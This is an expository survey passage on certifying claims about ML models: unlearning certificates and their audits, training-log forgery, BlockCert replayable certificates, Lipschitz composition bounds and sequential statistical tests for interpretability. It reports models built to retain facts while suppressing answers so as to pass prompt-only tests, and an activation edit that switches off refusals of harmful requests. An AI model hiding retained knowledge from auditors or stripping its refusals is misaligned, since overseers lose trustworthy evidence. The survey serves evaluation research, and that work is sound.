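The first version could truthfully have reported that "no candidate showed significant signs of retained knowledge", but that report would have been worthless because the test could not produce a significant result. Anyone can detect this problem from three numbers in the report, without running a model. Adding probes is an easy fix because they only have to be run through the models, whereas adding a forget fact would change the training. Eight probes would have been enough here. But meeting the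 condition only makes a significant result possible, and with four forget facts the screen can still miss weak traces of knowledge.

### The reference fails the certificate

The original certificate also had two fixed thresholds. The candidate's loss on the retained facts had to be at most 0.5 nats, and the candidate had to pass a round-trip test, in which the evaluator teaches it the forgotten facts again and checks that it ends up close to the model that first learned them. Relearning should undo a clean deletion but leave any other damage in place.

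Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed all three parts of the certificate. Yang and Yeung also ran the certificate on the retrained references, which it should accept, but it accepted the reference in only 1 of 45 cells. The candidates' low pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the unlearning methods were bad.

| Cells passed, out of 45 | Model that learned all the facts | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
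| Screen, on phrasings kept sealed until the end | 0 | 44 |
| Loss on retained facts | 4 | 11 |
| Round trip | 14 | 7 |

The problem was that the thresholds were too strict. Even the model that had learned the retained facts typically had a loss of 1.20 nats on them, so the certificate required a lower loss than training had produced. The round-trip threshold allowed too little for the change that any further training causes. When Yang and Yeung retaught the forget facts to a model that already knew them, it typically changed more than the threshold allowed.

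The witness property of certifying algorithms only rules out accepting a wrong answer, so a checker that rejects everything satisfies it. Designers should therefore also test a certificate on a case that ought to pass. The screen did well on both kinds of case, rejecting the model that had learned the facts in all 45 cells and accepting the reference in 44.

### When the certificate abstains

Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed thresholds with ones based on how much retraining varies. For one cell in each model family, they retrained the reference three times and measured how much the results differed on individual facts. This gave a tolerance of 0.82 to 2.92 nats, depending on the family. A candidate now had to pass the screen and come within this tolerance of the reference on the forget facts. They also set the limits on other damage relative to what the model that had learned the facts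 could achieve.

The new certificate accepted 38 candidates in 15 cells. In the other 30 cells, it reported "uncertified" instead of recommending the best available candidate. This design is sensible because someone choosing among candidates needs to know when all of them are bad.

However, 29 of the 38 accepted candidates came from the Qwen family, where the tolerance was 2.92 nats, slightly more than the 2.82 nats that had counted as evidence of retained knowledge. These candidates also passed the screen, but I would not put much weight on them. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance to every family, only 4 candidates in 4 cells passed. Because the certificate is easiest to earn where retraining is noisiest, three runs are too few to estimate the noise. The new thresholds also depend on the retrained reference, so a company without one couldn't use them.

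Without a retrained model for reference, a company has no good standard for judging whether some facts have been unlearned. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, a model retrained without some of these authors still had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the answers about them, because the answers follow a predictable style. On new questions chosen as probes, the loss was about 8 nats. The screen rejected every candidate because it required a higher loss than a model that had never seen the data would have.

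Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this limit. Suppose two situations look identical to the company, but the retrained model would be more accurate on the deleted facts in one than in the other. A company following any fixed rule must pick the same candidate in both, so if no candidate is right for both, its choice will be wrong in at least one.

### Suppressed answers

The certificate also assumes that nobody has deliberately hidden knowledge in the model. Yang and Yeung built models to retain the facts but suppress the answers. In 12 of 45 cells, such a model passed every test that only ran it on prompts. Relearning would reveal the retained knowledge, because the model would recover the answers almost immediately. Inspecting its weights might also reveal it. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their certificate to models that ordinary unlearning methods produce. No finite set of prompts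 can certify removal in general, as a later section explains.

### Scores near chance

Gulati and Wunder used retraining to test a different score, the AUROC of membership inference, which predicts from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. Evaluators often take an AUROC near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting, because the deleted records then look like records the model has never seen.

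Researchers fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records each, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. The retrained models should have scored about 0.5. Both scored 0.47 on the ArxivMIA benchmark, but they scored 0.122 and 0.257 on BookMIA, so an evaluator using BookMIA would have concluded that complete retraining had failed to remove the records.

The likely cause is that BookMIA's "unseen" books come from a different collection than the deleted books, so the test partly measured the difference between the two collections. When Gulati and Wunder used unseen books from the same collection, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this only after seeing the problem, and with only one of the two models.

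A score near 0.5 can also come from a broken model. Gulati and Wunder tested an unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set. In four of its seven settings, the membership score averaged close to chance, but perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss per token) on the retained records rose by factors of 13 to 49 million. No setting of the three unlearning methods they tested on ArxivMIA passed all their criteria, which also covered usefulness and whether the change was specific to the deleted records.

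To save compute, they propose retraining a limited number of times to validate the score, then using it for later deletion requests. This is realistic for fine-tuning on known records, but much less so for the original training of a large model.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning relies on a mathematical proof instead of tests. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$, and let $U$ be an unlearning procedure. For a forget set $D_f$, let $D_r$ be the remaining data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if some reference training procedure $\bar A$ satisfies, for every forget set and every set $S$ of possible models,

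$$\Pr[\,U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S\,] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\,\bar A(D_r) \in S\,] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

For example, let $S$ be the set of models that reveal a particular patient's diagnosis, and suppose that retraining without the patient's record produces such a model once in a thousand runs. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, unlearning produces one at most 1.1 times in a thousand. If $\varepsilon = 5$, the limit is 148 times in a thousand, which is a weak guarantee.

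These probabilities are over the random choices in training and unlearning, so $\varepsilon$ is a property of the procedure, and nobody can calculate it from a single released model's weights. To rely on the guarantee, a user has to know that the company ran the certified procedure and that the proof's assumptions hold.

The definition also requires only that the model behave like a retrained one, whatever that behaviour is. If other records reveal the patient's diagnosis, the retrained model may reveal it too. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an image generator that produced recognisable pictures of SpongeBob although its openly licensed training data contained none. Someone who wants to prevent such pictures needs a guarantee about outputs, which even perfect unlearning can't provide.

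Some guarantees concern behaviour. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, fit simple statistical models to the data with and without the forget set, and use the difference to correct a classifier's outputs. They bound the average divergence between the corrected outputs and those of an ideal retrained classifier. In the simplest version, the correction moves the outputs no further from the ideal on average, provided that the statistical model of the retained data is the better of the two approximations to the ideal. A user can test this condition only in part. Because the bound is an average over inputs, it also does not protect any particular person.

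### Auditing the guarantee from outside

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests claims of certified unlearning with a guessing game. The auditor doesn't need to understand the training and unlearning procedures but must be able to run them many times.

In the simplest game, a coin flip decides which of two batches joins the training data. The company trains a model, then makes it unlearn that batch. The auditor has to guess from the resulting model which batch it was.

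If the procedure is $(\varepsilon, 0)$-certified, both possible results are within a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the same retrained reference, and so within a factor $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other. The auditor therefore guesses "batch 1" at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times as often when this is right as when it is wrong, and the same goes for "batch 2". If $p$ is the share of correct guesses, then

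$$p \le e^{2\varepsilon}(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Apart from sampling error, an auditor who is right 90% of the time has shown that $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.1, so a claim of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would be false.

This simple game can't establish large values of $\varepsilon$ without a huge number of runs. Even if all 1,000 of 1,000 guesses are correct, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.997 and $\varepsilon$ at least 2.9. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore let the auditor guess about many batches in each run. Their main experiment with small photographs used 4,500 candidate images, half of them in the training data. The auditor guessed about 3,000 and abstained on the rest. Random guessing would get about 1,500 right, and a result far above that supports a much higher bound.

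The method with the worst (highest) bound, 142.5, was labeled "certified" and came with a proof. The proof assumes that the training loss is convex in the model's weights, which isn't true of the neural network in the test. Methods with no proof, such as training further on the retained data, had bounds of around 80.

The bound of 142.5 strictly applies only to guarantees with $\delta = 0$. For a guarantee with a small positive $\delta$, it is strong evidence of failure but not a refutation.

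Two methods whose proofs do cover neural networks passed the audit. One of them had bounds of about zero, even when its settings guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 100{,}000$, which is no guarantee in practice. Either this method unlearns much better than its proof shows, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains. On two simpler problems with convex losses, where Sarmasarkar and colleagues expected a tighter audit, procedures certified at $\varepsilon = 5$ gave bounds of no more than 0.29 and 1.45. A low bound is therefore poor evidence that a guarantee is true, although the audit can expose a false one.

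### Why the weights cannot show what was deleted

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining the final model can't settle whether it has unlearned the data, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

When a model with a single weight $w$ learns to predict a number using squared error, each training step moves $w$ towards the average of a small batch of examples. The batches {2, 6} and {3, 5} both have an average of 4, so they change $w$ by exactly the same amount. If someone asks the company that trained the model to delete the 6, the company can replace {2, 6} with {3, 5} in its training log. Every step in the new log is still consistent with the final weight, and the log no longer contains the 6, but the company has not changed the model.

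Real networks have millions of weights, so an exact match is much harder to find. But a verifier who repeats a training step must tolerate small differences, because different computers round differently. Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that matched closely enough for standard image models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) replies that such batches are extremely rare under realistic data distributions. This makes forgery less of a practical threat, but the final weights still reveal no more about which data produced them.

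Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for procedures, so a company can at most show that it ran a suitable procedure correctly. For certifying algorithms, a log of the run is a poor witness because the user cares only about the answer. But deletion is a claim about the model's history, so the user needs evidence about the run.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) tries to provide that evidence with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. As with proof-carrying code, the verifier doesn't have to trust the company's account of the computation. *zkUnlearner* also includes defences against two published ways of finding substitute batches. The proof can't show that the company has deleted every other copy of the data or the old model.

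### Evidence for the person who asked

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) argue in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate deletion to an outside observer. The person who requested the deletion can see only that the model's outputs no longer show signs of their data, which would also be true if the model retained the data but suppressed its answers.

Their remedy is to build the evidence into the model. They compare each answer's log-probability under the original and unlearned models, and call the deletion auditable if the gap is large for deleted records and small for retained ones. If an unlearning method doesn't produce a clear enough gap, a further training stage called GapWiden enlarges it.

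A large gap could help outsiders identify the deleted records, so a second stage, GapVeil, hides it. The original model drafts each answer, and the system measures the draft's gap. If the gap is too large, the original model tries again without the main words of the rejected draft, up to three times. With an 8-billion-parameter model on TOFU's largest forget set, the two stages raised the average AUROC for separating deleted from retained records from 0.944 to 0.997. The systems also preserved much more knowledge of the retained data.

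This is weak evidence for the user. The company calculates the gap from two models that only it holds. GapWiden trains on the quantity the audit measures, so a high score afterwards is a self-report, like the efficacy score of a ROME edit. The score also measures only how much less probable the old answers have become. A model that still contained the facts but suppressed the answers, like those Yang and Yeung built, could score very well.

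GapVeil also keeps the original model in service. In one example, the original model describes an invented geologist as a faculty member at the University of Karachi. After both stages, the system replies that she has no ties to any educational institution. If she were a real person, the company would still be running a model trained on her data, and the model would now be making false statements about her.

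## Replayable certificates for transformer blocks

In the deletion audits of the previous section, the person who asked for the deletion couldn't recompute the company's score, because the company held both models. With Sandro Andric's *BlockCert*, which was inspired by proof-carrying code, the developer publishes the files along with the scores, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Andric uses it mainly for extraction, which means rewriting parts of a transformer in an explicit form that people can inspect.

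### What the developer ships

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing attention heads and an MLP. BlockCert produces a substitute for each block, made up of files of weights and settings that a small Python interpreter applies in a fixed order. Each substitute comes with a certificate, a text file that names the model, describes the prompts and lists error figures, thresholds and hashes.

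To get the error figures, BlockCert runs the original model on the prompts and records the vectors that enter and leave the block at each token. It then gives the substitute the same inputs and measures the distance between its outputs and the recorded ones. The certificate reports:

- the largest and the mean distance over all tokens;
- activation coverage, the share of tokens with a distance below a small threshold, such as 0.01;
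- path coverage, the share of tokens for which discrete settings, such as which earlier tokens an attention head may use, match exactly;
- loss coverage, the share of the original model's total loss that comes from tokens whose own loss barely changes when the substitute replaces the block.

For the larger models, a block typically counts as certified if activation coverage is at least 94% and loss coverage at least 90%. These thresholds allow errors of any size on a few tokens. If 95 of 100 tokens had an error of 0.001 and the other five had an error of 50, activation coverage would still be 95%. The block would pass if those five tokens accounted for no more than a tenth of the loss.

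A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. BlockCert uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

### What the verifier recomputes

The verifier is another small Python program. It checks three things:

1. The hashes of the files match those in the certificate.
2. Recomputing the error and coverage figures gives the stated values, within a small tolerance.
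3. The label "certified" or "not certified" follows from those figures and the thresholds.

Replay takes little computing power. On a MacBook, replaying all 22 blocks of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, took about 16 seconds for ten prompts.

The verifier's acceptance shows only that these files give these numbers on these prompts. Andric describes the certificates as "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" and states that they offer no guarantee for unseen inputs.

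The developer supplies both the files and the certificate, so someone who replaced both would pass the hash check. A user therefore needs to get the hashes by a separate route or from an earlier record. In *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking computations on other people's hardware, the model's owner publishes a hash-based commitment to the weights before anyone uses the model.

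Andric doesn't clearly state whether the verifier reruns the original model or relies on the vectors the developer recorded. If it relies on the recordings, a dishonest developer could record the substitute's outputs instead of the original's and report an error of zero. A user can rule this out by downloading the original model and making the recordings again.

The tolerance is necessary because different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a verifier can demand exact equality only if the model, the software and the device are all fixed.

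But a tolerance can also let a cheat make small changes without being caught. Yao and colleagues tried to change models' answers while keeping every step within its theoretical worst-case rounding error, and succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B. No attack succeeded under much tighter limits based on the differences they had measured between real chips.

### A copy of the original weights

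In the BlockCert experiments, the substitute has the same architecture as the original block and uses a direct copy of its weights, although the word "extraction" suggests a simpler account of what the block does. Andric did no fitting or simplification, and attributes the remaining errors only to numerical differences between the original software and the interpreter. Small errors are therefore expected. They show that the interpreter implements the block correctly, but not that anyone now understands the block.

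On the first block of GPT-2 small, with two prompts, the mean error was about 0.0000002, and activation coverage was 100% to within rounding.

For TinyLlama, Andric used four short prompts with 90 tokens in total, and then ten "stress" prompts with 251 tokens, including legal contracts, poetry and code. Activation coverage was about 100% for eight of the 22 blocks and about 95.5% for most of the middle blocks. The lowest figure was 94.5%, for block 15, just above the 94% threshold. The developer chose that threshold, but the certificate includes the coverage itself, so a user can apply a stricter one.

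Andric also built a complete TinyLlama from substitutes. On the stress prompts, its perplexity differed from the original's by 0.00006, with both at about 253.16. This is good evidence that the copy is faithful, because a poor copy could easily have failed the test.

### From single blocks to the whole model

A small error in one block changes the input to the next, and later blocks can amplify the error. BlockCert includes a theorem that bounds the total error.

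The theorem uses Lipschitz constants, which measure how much a function can stretch distances. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le K\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

A function that doubles every number has a constant of 2, and one that adds 5 has a constant of 1.

Let $B_0, \dots, B_{L-1}$ be the original blocks and $\hat B_0, \dots, \hat B_{L-1}$ the substitutes. The theorem has two premises. First, for every possible input, the outputs of $B_i$ and $\hat B_i$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_i$. Second, neither $B_i$ nor $\hat B_i$ has a Lipschitz constant above $L_i$. Then for every input $x$, the original model $F$ and the model $\hat F$ built from substitutes satisfy

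$$\|\hat F(x) - F(x)\| \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{L-1} L_j .$$

The proof bounds the error one block at a time. If the two models are a distance $e$ apart before block $i$, the block turns this into a distance of at most $L_i e$, and the substitute's own error adds at most $\varepsilon_i$, so the models are at most $L_i e + \varepsilon_i$ apart afterwards. Applying this bound to each block in turn gives the formula.

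Suppose a model has 22 blocks, each with an error of 0.01. If every constant is 2, the limit is 0.01 after one block, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. It more than doubles each time and ends at $0.01 \times (2^{22} - 1) \approx 41{,}943$. The result depends heavily on the constant:

| Lipschitz constant of every block | Limit on the final error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 1.1 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 150 |
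| 2 | 41,943 |

Andric proved the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The check establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that TinyLlama satisfies them.

### Measured values in a proved theorem

Andric takes the errors $\varepsilon_i$ from measurements on the stress prompts, although the premise covers every possible input. The proof needs each block's error only at the vectors that the original model produces, so the largest measured error would be enough for the recorded prompts. But on those prompts anyone can run both models and compare the final outputs without a theorem. The theorem would be valuable for new prompts, where nobody has measured the errors.

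At least one of the measured values also seems to be the wrong quantity. The theorem needs the largest error, and Andric lists 0.024 as the worst case for block 15. Elsewhere, the *mean* error of that block on the stress prompts is 0.0238, with 95.5% of tokens at or below the coverage threshold. If the threshold was 0.01, the value Andric gives as an example, those tokens add at most 0.0096 to the mean. The other 4.5% must then have an average error of at least

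$$\frac{0.0238 - 0.0096}{0.045} \approx 0.32,$$

so the worst error is more than ten times the listed value. Lean can't catch a mistake like this, because it treats the number as an assumption.

The Lipschitz premise is harder to satisfy. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) that self-attention is not globally Lipschitz, meaning no finite constant works for all inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, reports the same result for the usual dot-product attention. TinyLlama rescales vectors before they reach the attention heads. This keeps them in a limited region where a finite constant can exist, though that constant may be enormous.

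Andric calculated upper limits of about 160,000 to 600,000 for five of TinyLlama's blocks. Even these limits depend partly on an analysis that covers only a small region of inputs. If the other 17 blocks have similar limits, the theorem's bound on the final error is above $10^{106}$, whereas the largest error Andric measured anywhere in the model was 2.13.

The true constants are probably much smaller than these limits, but one of Andric's experiments shows that they can't all be 1 or less. An edit to block 15 changed that block's output by at most 4.26 and the model's final vectors by up to 42.23. If every later layer had a constant of at most 1, the final change could not have exceeded 4.26. The simple sum that gives 0.22 in the example therefore doesn't apply to TinyLlama.

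A network can be trained to have small constants, but it becomes less accurate. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 145 million parameters and a proven limit of 10 on the constant for the entire network. It predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the constraints enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the proven limit rose to $10^{264}$.

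Andric is open about most of this, calling the global bound conditional, describing the Lipschitz property as a modelling assumption and acknowledging that the calculated limits are very loose. I think the word "certified" and the mention of Lean could still mislead someone who reads only the abstract, because the Lean proof adds no evidence about TinyLlama itself.

BlockCert's verifier runs in Python, outside Lean, but the proof and the numbers could be linked more closely. LeanDojo's *Verification Certificates* describes a checker that takes a certificate from an outside verification program and tests it against a definition of the network's behaviour in Lean. Rounding complicates this because the floating-point numbers that Lean computes with are not part of its logic, as *TorchLean* (2026) explains. *TorchLean* therefore includes a separate model of single-precision arithmetic that Lean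 can both run and reason about. Such a checker could confirm BlockCert's arithmetic on the recorded prompts, but the premises about all inputs would still need a proof.

### A proposed certificate for edits

Andric outlines an extension called BlockCert-Edit and presents its experiments as an illustration. The edit scaled the MLP's output in block 15 of TinyLlama and was meant to make the model refuse harmful requests more often. The test set had 12 harmless and 12 harmful prompts. A keyword search counted a reply to a harmful prompt as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and no phrase from a list of harmful ones.

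| Factor | Harmful requests refused, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 |

Andric chose a factor of 0.33 for the reference edit because a factor of 0 also spoiled one of the harmless replies. The certificate records the edit, a hash of the prompts and the scores before and after, so anyone can confirm that the edited model refuses 3 of these 12 requests. But Andric selected the factor on the same prompts, so the score is a self-report. Most settings also differ by a single reply. Similar edits to Llama-3.2-3B changed nothing, and a certificate can record that failure just as precisely.

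The composition theorem limits how far the edited model's vectors can move from the original's. A small limit could support a claim that the edit did little damage elsewhere, but it doesn't help show that the edit worked, because a successful edit has to change the model's behaviour on some prompts. To show that the edit removed a behaviour on prompts nobody has tried, a developer would need a different kind of proof, such as those in a later section that cover every input in a region.

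### Failures that replay can catch

Replaying a certificate proves little, but it guards against common failures. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rerun 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, counting minor ones such as code that crashed until someone fixed it. One project, on erasing concepts from language models, reported results from probes and attacks, but its published code included neither the probe training nor the attack scripts. A developer required to ship a replayable certificate would have had to include both.

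Models also get swapped. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that a stranger can take over a deleted account's name on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and put a different model at the old address. A user who compares the new model's hash with the original's will notice the change.

Hashes are much less useful for a model that runs on someone else's server, because the operator can publish the hash of one file and run another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check based on their answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that differed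 from the reference model's. Users of a remote model therefore have to test the service's behaviour, which gives only statistical evidence.

Replay can also repeat a mistake. One of the AI-written projects that Bai and colleagues examined reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, an undisclosed limit. The rerun exposed this because the checking agent followed the written instructions and used all the examples. Running the original code again would have reproduced the 0.66, and the check would have passed. BlockCert's verifier uses the developer's interpreter, so a careful user should also recompute the figures with separate code written from the definitions.

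## Certificates from a limited number of experiments

Replaying a BlockCert certificate confirms measurements only on the recorded prompts. To make a claim about other prompts without trying them all, a tester can experiment on a random sample of them and accept a stated error rate, which is the largest chance that the procedure makes the claim when it is false. Most testers set this rate at 5%.

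### Swapping activations between inputs

Many of these experiments are interchange interventions, which swap in activations from a donor input. For example, the sentence about Mary and John ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". A donor prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", which changes the right answer to "John". The tester copies the outputs of a few attention heads at the last word of the donor prompt into the run on the original prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary". If swapping the outputs of a set of heads succeeds on nearly all pairs of prompts, those heads carry the information that decides the answer.

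Models that behave alike can differ in how many attention heads an intervention needs to succeed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He et al.) reports success rates on 2,048 pairs of prompts. To succeed more than 90% of the time, the intervention needed three heads in GPT-2 small but only two in five other models with the same architecture. All six models answered at least 98.9% of the prompts correctly.

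### Stopping at a good moment

Suppose that swapping some set of heads succeeds exactly half the time, and a tester wants to claim that it succeeds more often. The usual standard allows the claim if the observed number of successes, or more, would occur at most 5% of the time at a 50% success rate. With 20 swaps, the tester needs at least 15 successes, and the chance of a false claim is 2.1%.

Now suppose the tester applies the same standard after every swap and stops as soon as the result meets it. The tester could stop after 5 successes out of 5, 7 out of 8, 9 out of 11, 10 out of 13, 12 out of 16 or 13 out of 18. The chance of reaching one of these within 20 swaps is 9.9%, although each check on its own has an error rate below 5%. With no limit on the number of swaps, the tester would be certain to make the false claim eventually. Honest researchers can make this mistake, since they routinely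 look at their results after a few hundred runs and decide whether to continue.

### Bounds that allow for peeking

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one for each number of experiments, such that

$$\Pr(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\theta$ is the true average and $\delta$ the error rate. An ordinary 95% interval only needs to be reliable at a sample size fixed in advance. With a confidence sequence, all the intervals must contain $\theta$ at once, so the tester can look at any time and stop for any reason. Statisticians call such bounds anytime-valid.

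In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) builds a sequence of intervals by dividing the error rate $\delta$ among all possible stopping points. For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an ordinary interval that extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ on either side of the observed average. The sequence replaces $\delta$ with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These rates add up to $\delta$ over all $n$, so the chance that at least one interval misses $\theta$ is at most $\delta$.

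Suppose that 97% of swaps succeed throughout a test, and $\delta$ is 5%. The lower limits on the true success rate are then:

| Swaps so far | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.4% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 94.0% | 90.0% |

With a sample size fixed in advance, 377 swaps would be enough to claim a success rate above 90%. A tester who wants to be able to check the results during the experiment needs nearly 2,000 swaps.

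Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary here because it doesn't use the fact that nearly all the scores are the same. Asiaee therefore also uses a betting method. To rule out a true rate of 90% or less, the tester starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on success before each swap. With a suitable fixed bet, a success multiplies the money by 1.05 and a failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the game is fair, because $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$. If the rate is lower, the tester loses money on average.

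A fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. A tester who reaches 20 dollars can therefore claim a success rate above 90% with a 5% error rate, however often they checked the results. This takes 62 successes if there are no failures, and each failure raises the number needed by about 12. Asiaee's version adjusts the bets as results come in. For an exact copy of a network, it certified at least 90% agreement with the original after 64 experiments, compared with 889 for the Hoeffding sequence.

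### An average over stated interventions

Asiaee's framework requires the tester to define the reported number as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, keeping those whose activations varied most. The test swapped randomly chosen units between two images and compared the smaller network's answer with the original's. The networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A report that the smaller network is "99% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the swap probability.

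Testers who find a failure often want to try similar interventions, which makes failures look more common than they are. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the results. Suppose the stated distribution consists of 90% mild swaps, which never fail, and 10% severe swaps, which fail half the time. The true failure rate is 5%, but a tester who makes half of the swaps severe will see a 25% failure rate. Weighting each severe result by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each mild result by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 brings the average back to 5%. The tester can change the mix after every result, as long as they choose the new mix before seeing the next result. A fixed share of the interventions always comes from the stated distribution, which keeps the weights from becoming very large.

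In Asiaee's tests, this kept adaptive sampling valid but didn't make it faster. A sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 3,800 experiments to certify a network only slightly above the threshold, while ordinary random sampling needed 1,217. Ordinary sampling had the lower median even for showing that a poor copy was poor (88 against 118), though each figure comes from only five runs.

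Readers can also mistake a valid bound for evidence of a different claim. When Asiaee copied the activations of GPT-2 small's three name-mover heads from a clean run into a run on a corrupted prompt, this restored 96.4% of the lost behaviour on average. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 90% after 110 experiments. This doesn't show that the model needs these heads to do the task, since setting them to zero in the ablation experiments described earlier lowered its margin by only 11%.

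### One witness among many candidates

Researchers usually find a circuit by searching through many candidates, and the best candidate's score is often partly due to luck. He and colleagues tested the common practice of measuring every candidate on the same batch of prompts and claiming that one exceeds a threshold if its measured success rate does. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the best candidate's true success rate, so any such claim was false. This practice led to a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

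Their alternative, the witness certificate, gives each candidate its own evidence score, which behaves like the money in the betting game, and averages the scores. If no candidate really exceeds the threshold, every game is fair or losing, and so is the average, which then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If one candidate does exceed the threshold, its score can raise the average to 20 by itself, but with 100 candidates it might have to reach 2,000. In the simple betting game, this takes 156 successes in a row instead of 62, and with a million candidates it takes 345. Multiplying the scores is also valid, but in language models it needed 5 to 143 times as many interventions, because it also gathers evidence about candidates that the claim doesn't concern.

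To measure the certificate's error rate, He and colleagues tested it on claims they knew to be false. They used recurrent networks with six hidden units, small enough for them to calculate every success rate exactly. In the hardest case, every candidate was exactly at the threshold, so the claim that one exceeded it was only just false. The certificate wrongly accepted this claim in 1.4% of 50,000 simulated audits, below the allowed 5%. It accepted no claims in 3,600 audits of false claims about language models.

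He and colleagues then audited seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, for which nobody knew the right answers. Before the first live test, they registered each claim, its candidates and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Since each certificate has its own 5% error rate, some of the 220 could be false. But every certified set also exceeded its threshold on at least 5,000 new pairs of prompts.

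They also certified an intervention that switches off a behaviour. In five of the models, 120 to 200 live tests were enough to certify that removing one direction from the activations stops refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests. On 572 such requests, the refusal rate fell from 65–91%, depending on the model, to at most 1.4%. A reply counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so the result doesn't show how harmful the replies were.

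Showing that no smaller set of heads would be enough takes many more interventions, because the tester has to rule out every smaller set. Testing each head in a model on its own took about 1,000 interventions, and testing every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

### Circuits that survive changes to the data

The circuit that a search finds also depends on the examples it uses. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to certify that a circuit would stay the same if those examples changed slightly. They run the search 1,000 times on random subsets of the images, leaving out each image with 60% probability. They include a neuron in the circuit only if they can conclude that the search selects it more than 95% of the time.

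Replacing one image can change a neuron's selection rate by at most 40 percentage points, because the search leaves out that image 60% of the time. A neuron selected in more than 95% of runs would therefore still be selected in most runs, at a rate above 55%.

The theorem in the paper states that the neuron stays in the certified circuit, which is a stronger claim than the proof establishes. For example, the search might always select a neuron from the original images but never select it when the new image is present. After the replacement, the neuron's selection rate is 60%, which is still a majority but too low for the certified circuit. The theorem covers "fewer than $r$" edits, and $r$ is 1 in all the experiments, so as written it covers no edits there. With settings that give a larger $r$, this example would contradict the theorem.

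Even a perfectly stable circuit could be wrong. If all the photographs show dogs on grass, the search might select a grass detector every time. Anani and colleagues also report that when they kept only the certified circuit for a class of photographs, the network recognised 96% of that class, compared with 86% for ordinary circuits about twice the size. It recognised only 1% of the images from other classes, which they take as a sign that the circuit is specific to its class. But a network that answered "dog" to every photograph would score 100% and 0% on these measures.

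### A correct procedure with a false premise

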